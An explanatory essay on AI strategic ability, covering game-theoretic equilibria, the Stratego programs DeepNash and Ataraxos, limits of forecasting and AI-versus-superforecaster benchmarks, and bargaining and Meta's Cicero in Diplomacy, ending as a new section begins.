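Bob can make a similar calculation. If he calls with probability c, Ann averages c/2 coins if she never bluffs and 1 − c if she always bluffs. These are equal when c = 2/3, and she then averages a third of a coin however often she bluffs. Ann's and Bob's strategies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

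Against Bob's equilibrium strategy, a bluff loses Ann one coin on average, the same as checking would. Bluffing is useful even without acting talent because it forces Bob to call often, and his calls cost him an extra coin whenever she has a high card.

Both players have to choose unpredictably, for instance by rolling a die. If Ann could foresee Bob's decisions, she would bluff only when he was about to fold, and her average winnings would double to two-thirds of a coin.

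### What the equilibrium guarantees

The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. At the equilibrium, Bob can't improve his own result by changing strategy, so he can't make Ann's worse either. Her third of a coin is safe against any opponent, even a far more intelligent one who knows her full strategy, as long as the die rolls stay secret.

The same reasoning applies to Bob. If he calls at random with probability two-thirds, no opponent, however good, can win more than a third of a coin per round from him on average. If he and Ann swapped seats after each round, he could guarantee at least breaking even on average. A person can play this game optimally by rolling a die, and a superintelligent opponent would have no advantage. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has such an equilibrium, but in large games nobody can calculate it exactly. People play those games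 imperfectly, and a machine can beat them by playing closer to the equilibrium.

An equilibrium strategy is safe, but it can win less than a strategy that exploits an opponent's mistakes. If Bob folds to every bet, Ann could win a whole coin per round by always bluffing, but her equilibrium strategy still wins only a third of a coin. If she switches to always bluffing and Bob notices, he can start calling every time and reduce her average to zero.

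With three or more players, the guarantee disappears. In one simple game, three people each show heads or tails at the same moment, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a coin. If everyone chooses at random, the players are in equilibrium and each averages zero. But two players could secretly agree to match each other every time, switching unpredictably between heads and tails. The third player would then be the odd one out in half the rounds and lose an average of one coin per round, whatever they did. An equilibrium ensures only that no player can gain by deviating alone, so it doesn't protect against players who coordinate. Even without collusion, one player's mistake can hurt a second player and benefit a third.

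Shared interests cause a different problem. Two drivers meeting on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they collide, even though each is playing an equilibrium strategy. Most wars and elections involve several parties or some common interests, so a machine strategist couldn't rely on the two-player guarantee in them.

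### Poker

Poker programs usually approach an equilibrium by tracking regret, a running total of how much better each alternative at each decision would have done. A program plays against itself many times, updating these totals and choosing actions in proportion to them. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of its strategies converges to an equilibrium.

Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University that used a method of this kind, beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in January 2017. Two years later Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player tables, although it had no theoretical guarantee with that many players. Poker's rules forbid collusion, which removes much of the danger of facing several opponents.

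Hold'em has relatively little hidden information. A player's two cards can form only 1,326 different hands, so a program can keep track of every one. Stratego, a board game in which two armies try to capture each other's flag, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements of the pieces by Sokota and colleagues' count, too many for any computer to list.

### Stratego and DeepNash

Each Stratego player secretly places 40 pieces on the nearest four rows of a 10×10 board. The players then take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both and usually remove the lower-ranked one. Bombs and the flag never move, so a piece that has moved is neither. According to Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego*, a player with fewer pieces can still have the advantage if the opponent knows less about them.

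Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies in such games. In rock-paper-scissors, a program may learn to play paper against rock, then scissors against paper, then rock again. DeepMind's program DeepNash (2022) avoided this by adding a penalty for straying too far from a reference strategy. It learned to play the game with this penalty, made the result its new reference strategy, and repeated the process. It did not use search, because existing search methods could not handle so much hidden information.

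In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, a Stratego website, and DeepMind reported that this put it among the site's top three players of all time. Sokota and colleagues argue that the result was less impressive than it sounds, because most strong players had left Gravon by then and the opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for its weaknesses. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but it lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players who tried it.

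### How Ataraxos works

Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos. They released a preprint in November 2025, and *Nature* published the work in October 2026. Ataraxos starts with only the rules and trains two neural networks together through self-play.

The set-up network arranges the army before the game. It fills one square at a time, giving each type of piece a probability that depends on the pieces already placed. The move network then plays the game, giving each legal move a probability and estimating the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. It learns from games that start with these set-ups, and the results of those games show which set-ups work. In one test, the team replaced the learned set-ups with random ones, and the program improved much less. Random set-ups are weak, and training on them also left the move network with wrong assumptions about where opponents put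 their pieces.

To stop the program from cycling through the same strategies, the team rewards random play and limits how much the networks can change at once. The reward for random play and the size of the changes are both large early in training, when the program is weak, and shrink as it improves. Reducing the reward too slowly left the program's skill underdeveloped. When the team reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly at first but then became predictable, often easy to exploit, and less able to keep learning.

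After this training, a third network learns to predict the identities of the opponent's hidden pieces. It trains on positions from games the finished program played against itself, where every piece's identity is known. The evidence includes where each piece started and whether it has moved, threatened another piece or retreated. For example, a piece that retreats from a known captain is more likely to be weak.

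During a game, Ataraxos uses these guesses to search before each move:

1. It draws a sample of possible enemy arrangements, with the likelier ones appearing more often.
2. It tries each candidate move in these arrangements and lets the move network play both sides for up to 40 half-moves. Each simulated player sees only what that player would really see, which avoids strategy fusion.
3. It averages the network's estimates of the resulting positions to get a value for each candidate.
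4. It raises the probabilities of the better moves by a limited amount, then picks its move at random according to the new probabilities.

This takes about 1.3 seconds per move on one H100 chip. The team measured how much each part of the search contributes:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Search that guesses hidden pieces as if the opponent played at random | 2,148 |
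| Search with no limit on departing from the move network's choices | 1,733 |

Without the limit, search made the program 362 points worse than no search. It found moves that exploited the move network's peculiarities, which other opponents don't share. This harm is more certain than the benefit of good guesses about hidden pieces, because the ratings of the three versions with search are uncertain by roughly 30 to 50 points either way.

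Training Ataraxos's first two networks took a week on 16 H100 chips, and training the third took four days on four chips. The team estimates that this cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. A similar estimate for DeepNash is $3 million to $4.5 million. Ataraxos learned from 163 million games, compared with about 5.5 billion for DeepNash.

### The match against Pim Niemeijer

In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer of the Netherlands, who has won four world championships and spent over 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The games took place over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare. He also knew that the program would not adapt to him, which Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered a large handicap for Ataraxos.

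Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Counting draws as half a win, it scored 85 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. With only 20 games, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so the true lead could plausibly be as small as 160 points or larger than 600. This range also assumes that the games were independent, but Niemeijer could learn from each one before playing the next.

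It is much more certain that Ataraxos was the stronger player. It won 15 of the 16 games that were not drawn, and a fair coin would give at least 15 heads in 16 tosses only about once in 3,900 attempts. At the World Championship that August, Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees. Those opponents varied in strength, so this record is better evidence that it can handle many styles of play than that it is ahead of the very best players.

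Players noticed that Ataraxos moved in ways that made its pieces hard to identify. It used some bluffs less often than people do, but it also tried bluffs that people consider far too risky. When it was behind, it stalled and pestered its opponent, which some players thought rude. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) quotes Gabriele Farina, one of the developers, as saying that people may panic when their most valuable piece is exposed, while the program doesn't overreact and so gives nothing away.

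Niemeijer's search for weaknesses was a much milder test than the attack on the Go program KataGo, because he had only 20 games to practise in. A true equilibrium strategy would survive any such attack, but Ataraxos only approximates one, and its results against people don't show how close it is.

### Other games played in the dark

In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. Poker programs usually start their search from what both players know in common and consider every hand that each might hold. This becomes impractical when players hide much more from each other. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2026) present Obscuro, a program that searches without this common starting point. They report that it is the first superhuman program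 for Fog of War chess and that it was stronger than the best earlier program and its human opponents, including the world's best.

Obscuro's methods may also help with Stratego. Ataraxos's search imitates a single extra step of training, which limits how much it can gain from more computing time. Sokota and colleagues suggest using Obscuro's methods to get past that limit, which implies that their program could still improve.

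Machines have also become superhuman at a hidden-information game played in real time. In Generals.io, players expand across a grid, gather armies and try to capture the enemy's general. Each player sees only the area near their own territory. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for seven days on four graphics processors, with winning and losing as its only reward. It came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the game's public ladder and beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

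### How luck limits the win rate

Some of these programs are clearly better than the best humans yet still lose many games. Ataraxos's margin over Niemeijer was much smaller in Barrage, a faster version of Stratego with fewer pieces, than in the full game.

| Game | Human opponent | Program's wins, losses and draws | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Pim Niemeijer | 15, 1, 4 | 85% |
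| Barrage Stratego | Pim Niemeijer | 31, 14, 5 | 67% |
| Generals.io | One of the two strongest players | 189, 67, 0 | 74% |
| Generals.io | The other | 32, 18, 0 | 64% |

The losses could mean that the programs are still far from perfect, or that perfect play would lose nearly as often. Scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

Even a perfect player can lose the bluffing game. If Ann and Bob both play their equilibrium strategies, Ann loses about 44 per cent of the rounds, because she often has a low card and some of her bluffs fail. Luck also affects Stratego, although it has no cards or dice. A perfect player must choose set-ups and bluffs at random to stay unpredictable, and an opponent's wild guess will sometimes be right.

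AI researcher Paul Christiano made a rough estimate of this effect in the comments on a post by sanxiyn (2022), *DeepMind on Stratego, an imperfect information game*. Someone had asked why DeepNash didn't improve until it beat the best humans every time. Christiano, who said he hadn't played much Stratego, guessed that a reasonably strong player who took big risks could beat "God" in 10 to 20 per cent of games. If he is right, and if draws are ignored, even a perfect player could be only about 240 to 380 Elo points ahead of such an opponent.

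The post's author, who plays Stratego, partly agreed. Stratego is mostly a game of skill, and novices can't beat experts, but there is "a bit of rock-paper-scissors involved", so experts could sometimes beat a perfect player. DeepNash won all 30 of its games against Probe, a program that had won three computer championships, which fits the claim that luck can't make up for a large difference in skill.

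Another commenter, Dagon, illustrated the point with a version of rock-paper-scissors that has a fourth option, "nothing", which loses to the other three. Someone who often chooses "nothing" will lose badly to an expert. But a player who avoids it and chooses among the rest at random will at least break even on average against any opponent. Skill matters a great deal up to that level, but a more skilled opponent has no advantage over someone who has reached it.

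Niemeijer won 1 game of 20, or 5 per cent, which is below Christiano's range. The sample is too small to refute him, since a player with a 15 per cent chance of winning each game would win at most one of 20 games about 18 per cent of the time. Christiano suggested that people might do better if they knew their opponent was much stronger and played for a lucky win from the start, but it is unclear how large a risk Niemeijer was willing to take.

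Repetition reduces the effect of luck, as it does in a chess match. Ann wins only 56 per cent of single rounds against an equally perfect Bob, but after 100 rounds she will be ahead about 99 per cent of the time. When a government fights only one war, the better strategist may lose.

### Playing with a partner

Sokota and colleagues also tested their method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. Two copies of Ataraxos averaged 24.65 points out of a possible 25 and scored perfectly in 78 per cent of games. The copies had trained together, so they interpreted hints the same way. A human partner might interpret the same hints differently.

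Bridge combines this problem with competition. Before playing their cards, two pairs of partners bid for the right to choose the trump suit. Each bid also gives both the bidder's partner and the opponents information about the bidder's hand. *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, a Clubic article about the publication in *Nature*, describes bridge as a game that machines have not yet fully mastered. An AI system beat several world champions in 2022, but in a simplified version without the bidding.

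## How far ahead anyone can predict

To choose between two plans, a strategist has to predict where each would lead. In the games described so far, the rules determine what each move can do. Wars and elections also depend on the weather, accidents, rumours and the decisions of thousands of other people. If nobody can foresee these things more than a certain time ahead, being cleverer may not help a strategist plan further ahead than that.

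### Errors that grow exponentially

In a chaotic system, the same starting point always leads to the same result, so nothing happens by chance. But a forecaster never knows the starting point exactly, and a small initial error ε₀ grows after a time t to about

ε = ε₀e^(t/τ)

until it is as large as the system allows. Here τ is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows about 2.7 times.

A simple chaotic system takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it at each step and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.1, it gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. Suppose a forecaster measures the starting number as 0.100001. After ten steps the true value is 0.4 and the forecast is 0.401, which is still good. After 19 steps the true value is 0.8 and the forecast is about 0.32, which is useless.

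More precise measurements help surprisingly little. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches some size Δ, it lasts for a time

t = τ ln(Δ/ε₀)

Measuring a million times more precisely extends the forecast by τ ln 10⁶, or about 14 Lyapunov times. In the doubling example, that is 20 more steps. Improving accuracy from a metre to the width of an atom, a factor of ten billion, would add only 23 Lyapunov times.

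Fourteen Lyapunov times is two weeks if the Lyapunov time, τ, is a day, and 14 years if τ is a year. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Wars and economies have no accepted Lyapunov time, so the formula shows how a limit on strategy could arise but not how far ahead it would be.

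Chaos also affects details more than averages. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but they can predict that the month will be warmer than January. A general planning a campaign may only need to know which months are usually dry.

### Other reasons forecasts fail

People often call all unpredictable events chaotic, but forecasts also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with growing errors.

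| Cause | Example | Would a better reasoner predict more? |
|---|---|---|
| Chaos | The weather in three weeks | A little, with better measurements and models |
| Chance | When a radioactive atom will decay | No, once the odds are known |
| Missing information | A decision the enemy has made in secret | Yes, if there are clues or a way to find out |
| People who react to the forecast | An attack that the defenders now expect | Sometimes |

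People's reactions to a forecast can make it come true or fail. If a newspaper predicts that a bank will collapse, customers may withdraw their money and cause the collapse. If a general predicts an attack in the north and moves troops there, the enemy may attack in the south instead.

People whose plans have failed work out what got in the way and change their behaviour, which makes them harder to predict. A reader's comment on AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that this is a particular problem for machines, but human forecasters face the same difficulty. Reactions can also be easy to predict, since most people who feel threatened will try to protect themselves. A machine's advantage disappears only when the opponent's choice is truly random, as when a player rolls a die to decide whether to bluff.

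### Does unpredictability limit intelligence?

Monica Anderson (2010) and the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence (2016) argued that unpredictability limits intelligence itself. Kaj Sotala presents their argument and answers it in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016).

Lawrence's version starts from the computation needed to simulate the world exactly, which grows exponentially. Any real forecaster therefore has to simplify, and the resulting errors build up the further ahead the forecast goes. Beyond some point the errors make the prediction useless, and more computing power doesn't help. Because intelligent decisions depend on predictions, Lawrence concludes that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be, just as no machine tool can cut metal with infinite precision.

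Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but points out that people may be far from reaching them. Lawrence's argument counts against the claim that there is no ceiling, but it does little to show how far the ceiling is above human ability. To estimate that distance, Sotala turns to research on human experts.

Experience improves people's performance much more in some jobs than in others. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters among the experts who perform well, and intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and parole officers among those who perform badly. He attributed much of the difference to feedback. A weather forecaster does the same task every day and soon learns whether the forecast was right, while an intelligence analyst gets a new kind of problem each time and may never find out the answer.

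Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that people can trust it only where there are stable signs of what will happen and the expert has had enough practice to learn them. They thought long-term political forecasting offers almost no such signs. But they grouped warfare with poker, where results are very uncertain even though the best moves reliably improve a player's chances. If they are right, a strategist can be skilled without being able to predict who will win.

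Sotala argues that better tools and better minds can also make more of the world predictable. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until scientists developed modern meteorology. Klein found that people's mental simulations usually include only about three causes and six steps. One professor he interviewed used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would change after communism. Less skilled experts named only inflation and unemployment, and mostly followed their political leanings. The professor's main mistake was to expect unemployment to rise too fast, because he overestimated how ruthlessly the government would close unproductive factories. A computer model can include thousands of causes, and after a mistake like this its builders could add the government's caution about closing factories.

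However, considering an extra cause improves a forecast only if the forecaster knows its current value and how it affects everything else. Otherwise, as Lawrence argues, it adds another error. Sotala himself thinks the best human forecasters probably don't consider vastly more causes than ordinary forecasters do. This suggests that a small improvement in reasoning can make forecasts much better, but also that sheer memory is less important.

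### Doing better without predicting further

A strategist can also improve results without forecasting further ahead, by choosing plans that work in many futures. Suppose a general expects an attack from either the north or the south. Putting the whole army on the correct side is worth 10 points, and on the wrong side nothing. Keeping it in the middle is worth 6 points either way. The middle is the better choice on average unless the general is more than 60 per cent sure which side the attack will come from.

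In this example, better prediction can add at most 4 points, because someone who always knew where the attack would come would score 10 instead of 6. A general who can't predict the attack any better but thinks of a plan that scores 8 in both cases gains 2 points, half as much as perfect prediction would add.

A strategist can also change events so that there is less to predict. If the general destroys the southern bridges, the attack has to come from the north. Destroying them takes explosives and engineers as well as good judgement, so this approach depends partly on resources.

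Reacting faster also helps, because errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially. If someone corrects an error only after three Lyapunov times, it has grown twentyfold. If they react ten times as fast, it has grown by only 35 per cent. People balance a broom on one hand by making quick corrections, although they couldn't predict where it would fall if they let go. A fast machine could therefore keep an unpredictable situation under control for longer than a slower person could. The advantage is smaller when the slow part is moving troops or persuading voters, because deciding faster doesn't speed up either.

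### Scoring forecasts

To compare forecasters, researchers often use the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

B = (f − o)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an election victory an 80 per cent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the candidate wins and 0.8² = 0.64 if the candidate loses. Always answering 50 per cent gives a score of 0.25. Researchers average the scores over many questions, because one result says little about skill.

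If an event really has a chance p of happening, a forecaster's average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster can reduce the second term to zero by giving the right probability, but nobody can reduce the first. For an event with a 70 per cent chance, the lowest possible average score is 0.21. A forecaster who says 90 per cent averages 0.25, the same as one who knows nothing about the event and says 50 per cent.

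No forecaster can expect to score below the first term. Nobody knows how large it is for real political questions, because the true probabilities are unknown. It also depends on what information the forecaster has. If a minister has secretly decided to resign, a newspaper reader might reasonably put the chance at 60 per cent and expect a score of 0.24, while the minister's secretary could score close to zero.

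### Tetlock's experts and superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics, and found that their long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein took this as evidence that such forecasting is impossible, because large historical changes are too complex to foresee. To illustrate, they asked readers to imagine the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

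Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project had more encouraging results. Its volunteers competed to forecast events, mostly less than a year ahead, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union or Russian forces would enter the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv. The best volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to secret information. At the end of the first year they had a Brier score of 0.125, compared with 0.185 for the other volunteers. (Tetlock's figures are twice as high because he added the squared errors for "yes" and "no".) By the end of the second year their score had fallen to 0.035, though the two years' scores cover different questions.

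Superforecasters could also predict further ahead. Sotala reports that their forecasts for 300 days ahead were more accurate than other volunteers' forecasts for 100 days ahead. The Hindustan Times, citing a 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, gives 60 days instead of 100. Either way, they gained more than six months by making better use of mostly public information, so chaos can't have been what limited the other volunteers.

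One method superforecasters used was to break a question into parts. When the project asked whether scientists would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, superforecaster Bill Flack first checked whether it would still be detectable after so many years. He then listed the ways it could have got there, including poisoning by Israel, poisoning by Palestinian rivals and contamination after his death. Superforecasters also distinguished between probabilities as close as 3 and 4 per cent, and their scores got worse when researchers rounded their answers to the nearest 5 per cent.

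The two sets of findings are compatible, since the first concerned long-term forecasts and the second mostly concerned forecasts of events months ahead. Someone who can't foresee a shock may still be able to forecast what follows. Tetlock and his co-author Dan Gardner had no evidence that superforecasters could have foreseen the attacks of 11 September 2001, but thought these forecasters could have predicted some of the consequences, such as whether the Taliban would hand over Osama bin Laden.

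### AI forecasters on ForecastBench

AI forecasters are usually language models with software that searches for news, divides up the research and combines several predictions. The main public comparison with superforecasters is ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on events or estimate their probability. Software generates the other half from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts.

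In 2025 superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model then listed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later extrapolated that AI would catch up in November 2026. AI seems to have caught up sooner. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

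For Cassi's system, the best of them, the test gave a p-value of 0.41. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least that large in the same direction about 41 per cent of the time. Their accuracy may still differ, because a test with wide margins of error can miss a real difference.

The human forecasts are also old. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024, of which 57 market questions and 521 database questions have since had an outcome, according to a pseudonymous analysis of the Forecasting Research Institute's data (Dominus 2026, in *The Copier Line*). The AI systems answered entirely different questions, so the benchmark adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure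 (Yet)* that this is an extrapolation and not a direct contest. But the institute also warns that the comparison gets less reliable with time, and it plans to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

On market questions, Cassi's system scored 76.6 in August 2026 and the superforecasters scored 75.6, on an index where an uninformed guess scores 50 and a perfect forecast scores 100. But ForecastBench gives its forecasters a recent market price, which sums up what a crowd thinks. Dominus calculates that copying the price would score about 71. The institute's own test models scored about 52 without the price and 68 with it, so they would have done better by copying the price.

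Dominus also tested whether 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, had beaten the price. After he corrected for running so many tests, none clearly had, and 442 had clearly done worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat it when he tested them without the correction. He considers omitting it fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. The best AI forecasters therefore seem to match the best people, and both seem slightly better than the crowd.

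These scores also roughly indicate how much forecasts could still improve. On the 57 market questions, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100. Someone who knew the future would score 0, only 0.083 better than the superforecasters, and the floor may make the possible improvement much smaller. These questions are easier than many that strategists face, because markets are almost certain of the answer to about half of them.

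### Tests on the same questions

The forecasting website Metaculus ran a more direct comparison from January to April 2026. Ten of its professional forecasters and a team of the best AI systems, or bots, answered the same 99 questions about future events. The bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. On average the bots scored 1.25 points lower, with a 95 per cent margin of error from 4.87 points lower to 2.37 higher. On a yes-or-no question, scoring 1.25 points lower means giving the true answer a probability about 1 per cent smaller, such as 69.1 per cent instead of 70.

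In four earlier rounds, the bots trailed by 8.9 to 20 points with no clear sign of improvement, so the 2026 result was a sudden jump. But the professionals still did better on 64 per cent of the questions, and nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

Live tests like this one are more reliable than tests on past events, whose outcomes may already be in a language model's training data. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites this problem as a reason to doubt several earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters.

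On 5 September 2026, an AI system became the first to win one of Metaculus's seasonal forecasting cups. Among hundreds of entrants, AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond a ship's passengers. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat the systems of four companies that had together raised over $15 million.

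The finishing places don't show how close the contest was. With hundreds of entrants, the winner probably needed luck as well as skill. The Hindustan Times points out that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, one of the AI companies, describes such wins as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

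| Test | Questions | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, market questions, August 2026 | 57 for people, others for AI | 39 superforecasters | Best AI 76.6, people 75.6 |
| Metaculus, spring 2026 | 99, the same for both | 10 professionals | AI team 1.25 points behind, within the margin of error |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | The same for both | Hundreds of entrants of mixed ability | AI first, second and fifth |

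The forecaster at Telling the Future thinks AI's main advantage is how much research it can do. In half an hour, an AI system can do work that would take him a week. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia and checked Vatican newsletters for one about the Pope's travel plans. More research mostly helps with missing information and doesn't overcome chaos or chance. He also thinks AI systems can probably still improve, because they make errors that developers could fix fairly easily, such as failing to open some web pages.

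### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They made a similar prediction about persuasion. A critic says in the LessWrong essay *AI is not normal technology* that both predictions are already false or soon will be.

The forecasting evidence doesn't show that AI can greatly outdo trained people. At most it shows AI equalling them, and the direct comparison found the professionals slightly ahead. The tests also mix geopolitics with business, sport and economic data. In the spring 2026 test, the bots did better than the professionals on questions with a numerical answer and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though the samples were small.

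But the results don't confirm the prediction either. If trained people are already close to the floor, AI forecasters should level off soon after catching up with them, but if people are still well above it, AI should pull ahead. Parity in 2026 fits both possibilities, because a system on its way past the human level would match it at some point. The speed of recent improvement is only weak evidence that it will continue, since S-shaped growth also looks fast before it levels off.

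The outcome also depends on whether the people are allowed to use AI. Metaculus described an experiment with 991 participants in which people with an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 language model, were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate.

### The forecasts a strategist needs

Nearly all these tests measure how well a forecaster predicts what will happen, but a strategist also needs to know what would happen under each of several plans. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute thought the systems had improved on such questions but were still behind top superforecasters.

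A correct prediction of what will happen if some event occurs can still mislead a strategist. Suppose a bad economy turns voters against the government and continues after the election. The economy is then more likely to be bad if the opposition wins, even though the opposition didn't cause the problem. To choose a plan, a strategist has to separate the plan's effects from what tends to happen alongside it.

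AI's long-term forecasts are almost untested, because good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage on questions that take years to settle. Both human and AI forecasters have been unusually bad at predicting AI. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among their failures. Forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before, which works poorly when a field is changing fast.

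History can't show what would have happened under another plan, so researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. They can load a saved game, change one decision and play it forward many times to see how the range of outcomes shifts. They can then check an AI forecaster's answers to "what if" questions against those outcomes, though Freeciv is much easier to predict than real politics.

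## Persuading, bargaining and making alliances

A strategist can sometimes change what other people do by talking to them. Governments form alliances, parties form coalitions and companies sign contracts with others who want some of the same things but disagree about the rest. But in zero-sum games such as two-player poker and Stratego, neither player has a reason to believe anything the other says.

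### A bargain that calculation can't settle

Suppose two people can share 100 coins if they agree on how to split them. Each secretly writes down a demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each gets what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

Asking for 50 each is a Nash equilibrium, since anyone who asked for more would get nothing and anyone who asked for less would give up coins. So are 60 and 40, and 99 and 1. In whole coins, there are 101 such splits. A computer can list them instantly, but more computation won't show which one the other person has in mind. The equal split stands out, and most people would probably choose it. But if everybody expected the older player to get 60, that split would be just as stable.

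The best demand depends on what other people demand. If some people ask for 50 and the rest ask for 60, a player who asks for 50 gets 50 coins from the first group and nothing from the second, while a player who asks for 40 gets 40 from everyone. Asking for 50 is better only if more than 80 per cent of people are in the first group, and a player can find that out only by observing people or learning from someone who has.

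Self-play can make a program worse at bargaining with people. Two copies of a program might learn that the player named first asks for 60 and the other asks for 40. They would always reach agreement with each other, but a copy named first would get nothing from a person who asked for 50.

Better reasoning may also bring no advantage when the other side can't or won't change its demand. If two players are dividing 100 and one has a firm reputation for never accepting less than 90, the other's best reply is to ask for 10, however intelligent that player is.

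Promises add the problem of trust. Imagine two allies who can help each other every turn, where helping costs 1 point and gives the ally 3. If both help, each gains 2 points per turn. An ally who takes the help and gives none gains 3 points once, but then the alliance ends. If there is a probability δ that the game continues after each turn, keeping the promise is worth 2/(1 − δ) points on average, so it pays when

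2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3

which means that δ must be at least one-third. Even then, each ally has to believe that the other expects the alliance to last. If neither expects any help, neither gains by offering it, so mutual distrust is an equilibrium too.

### How Cicero played Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy combines all these difficulties. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War and compete for territories called supply centres. Every turn they negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. An army often needs another player's support to advance, but no promise of support is binding.

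Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues presented Cicero, a program from Meta, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). They explain that in games that require cooperation, unlike two-player zero-sum games, a program trained by self-play may fail with human partners "even with infinite compute", because it can settle on conventions that people don't share. The team had seen this with an earlier program, which was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy without messages but did badly in games with several people.

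Cicero therefore learned from people as well as from self-play. Its language model trained on text from the internet and then on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 online games. A separate planning program decided what to do, and the two worked together like this:

1. The planner predicted every player's moves from the board and from Cicero's conversations.
2. It chose moves for Cicero, along with moves for the player Cicero was talking to that would help Cicero and that the other player might plausibly make.
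3. The language model wrote a message to fit those moves, such as a request for support in Bulgaria.
4. Filters discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave away something an enemy could use.
5. The planner repeated its work whenever Cicero sent or received a message.

To predict other players, the planner assumed that they want good results but don't stray too far from what people usually do. For fixed behaviour by everyone else, the probability it gave to an action a was proportional to

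τ(a) e^(Q(a)/λ)

where τ(a) is how often people take that action in such a situation, Q(a) is how much the player would gain from it, and λ sets how closely the player follows human habits. Suppose people keep a certain promise 80 per cent of the time, and keeping it is worth 1 point while breaking it is worth 2. With λ at 10 the formula gives a 78 per cent chance that the player keeps the promise. With λ at 1 the chance is 60 per cent, and at 0.25 it is only 7 per cent.

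In the game Diplomacy, Cicero judged a promise by how people usually act after a similar conversation and by what the other player would gain from breaking it. It did this instead of using a lie detector. Its own messages were mostly honest, although Diplomacy players often lie.

### Why Cicero was not superhuman

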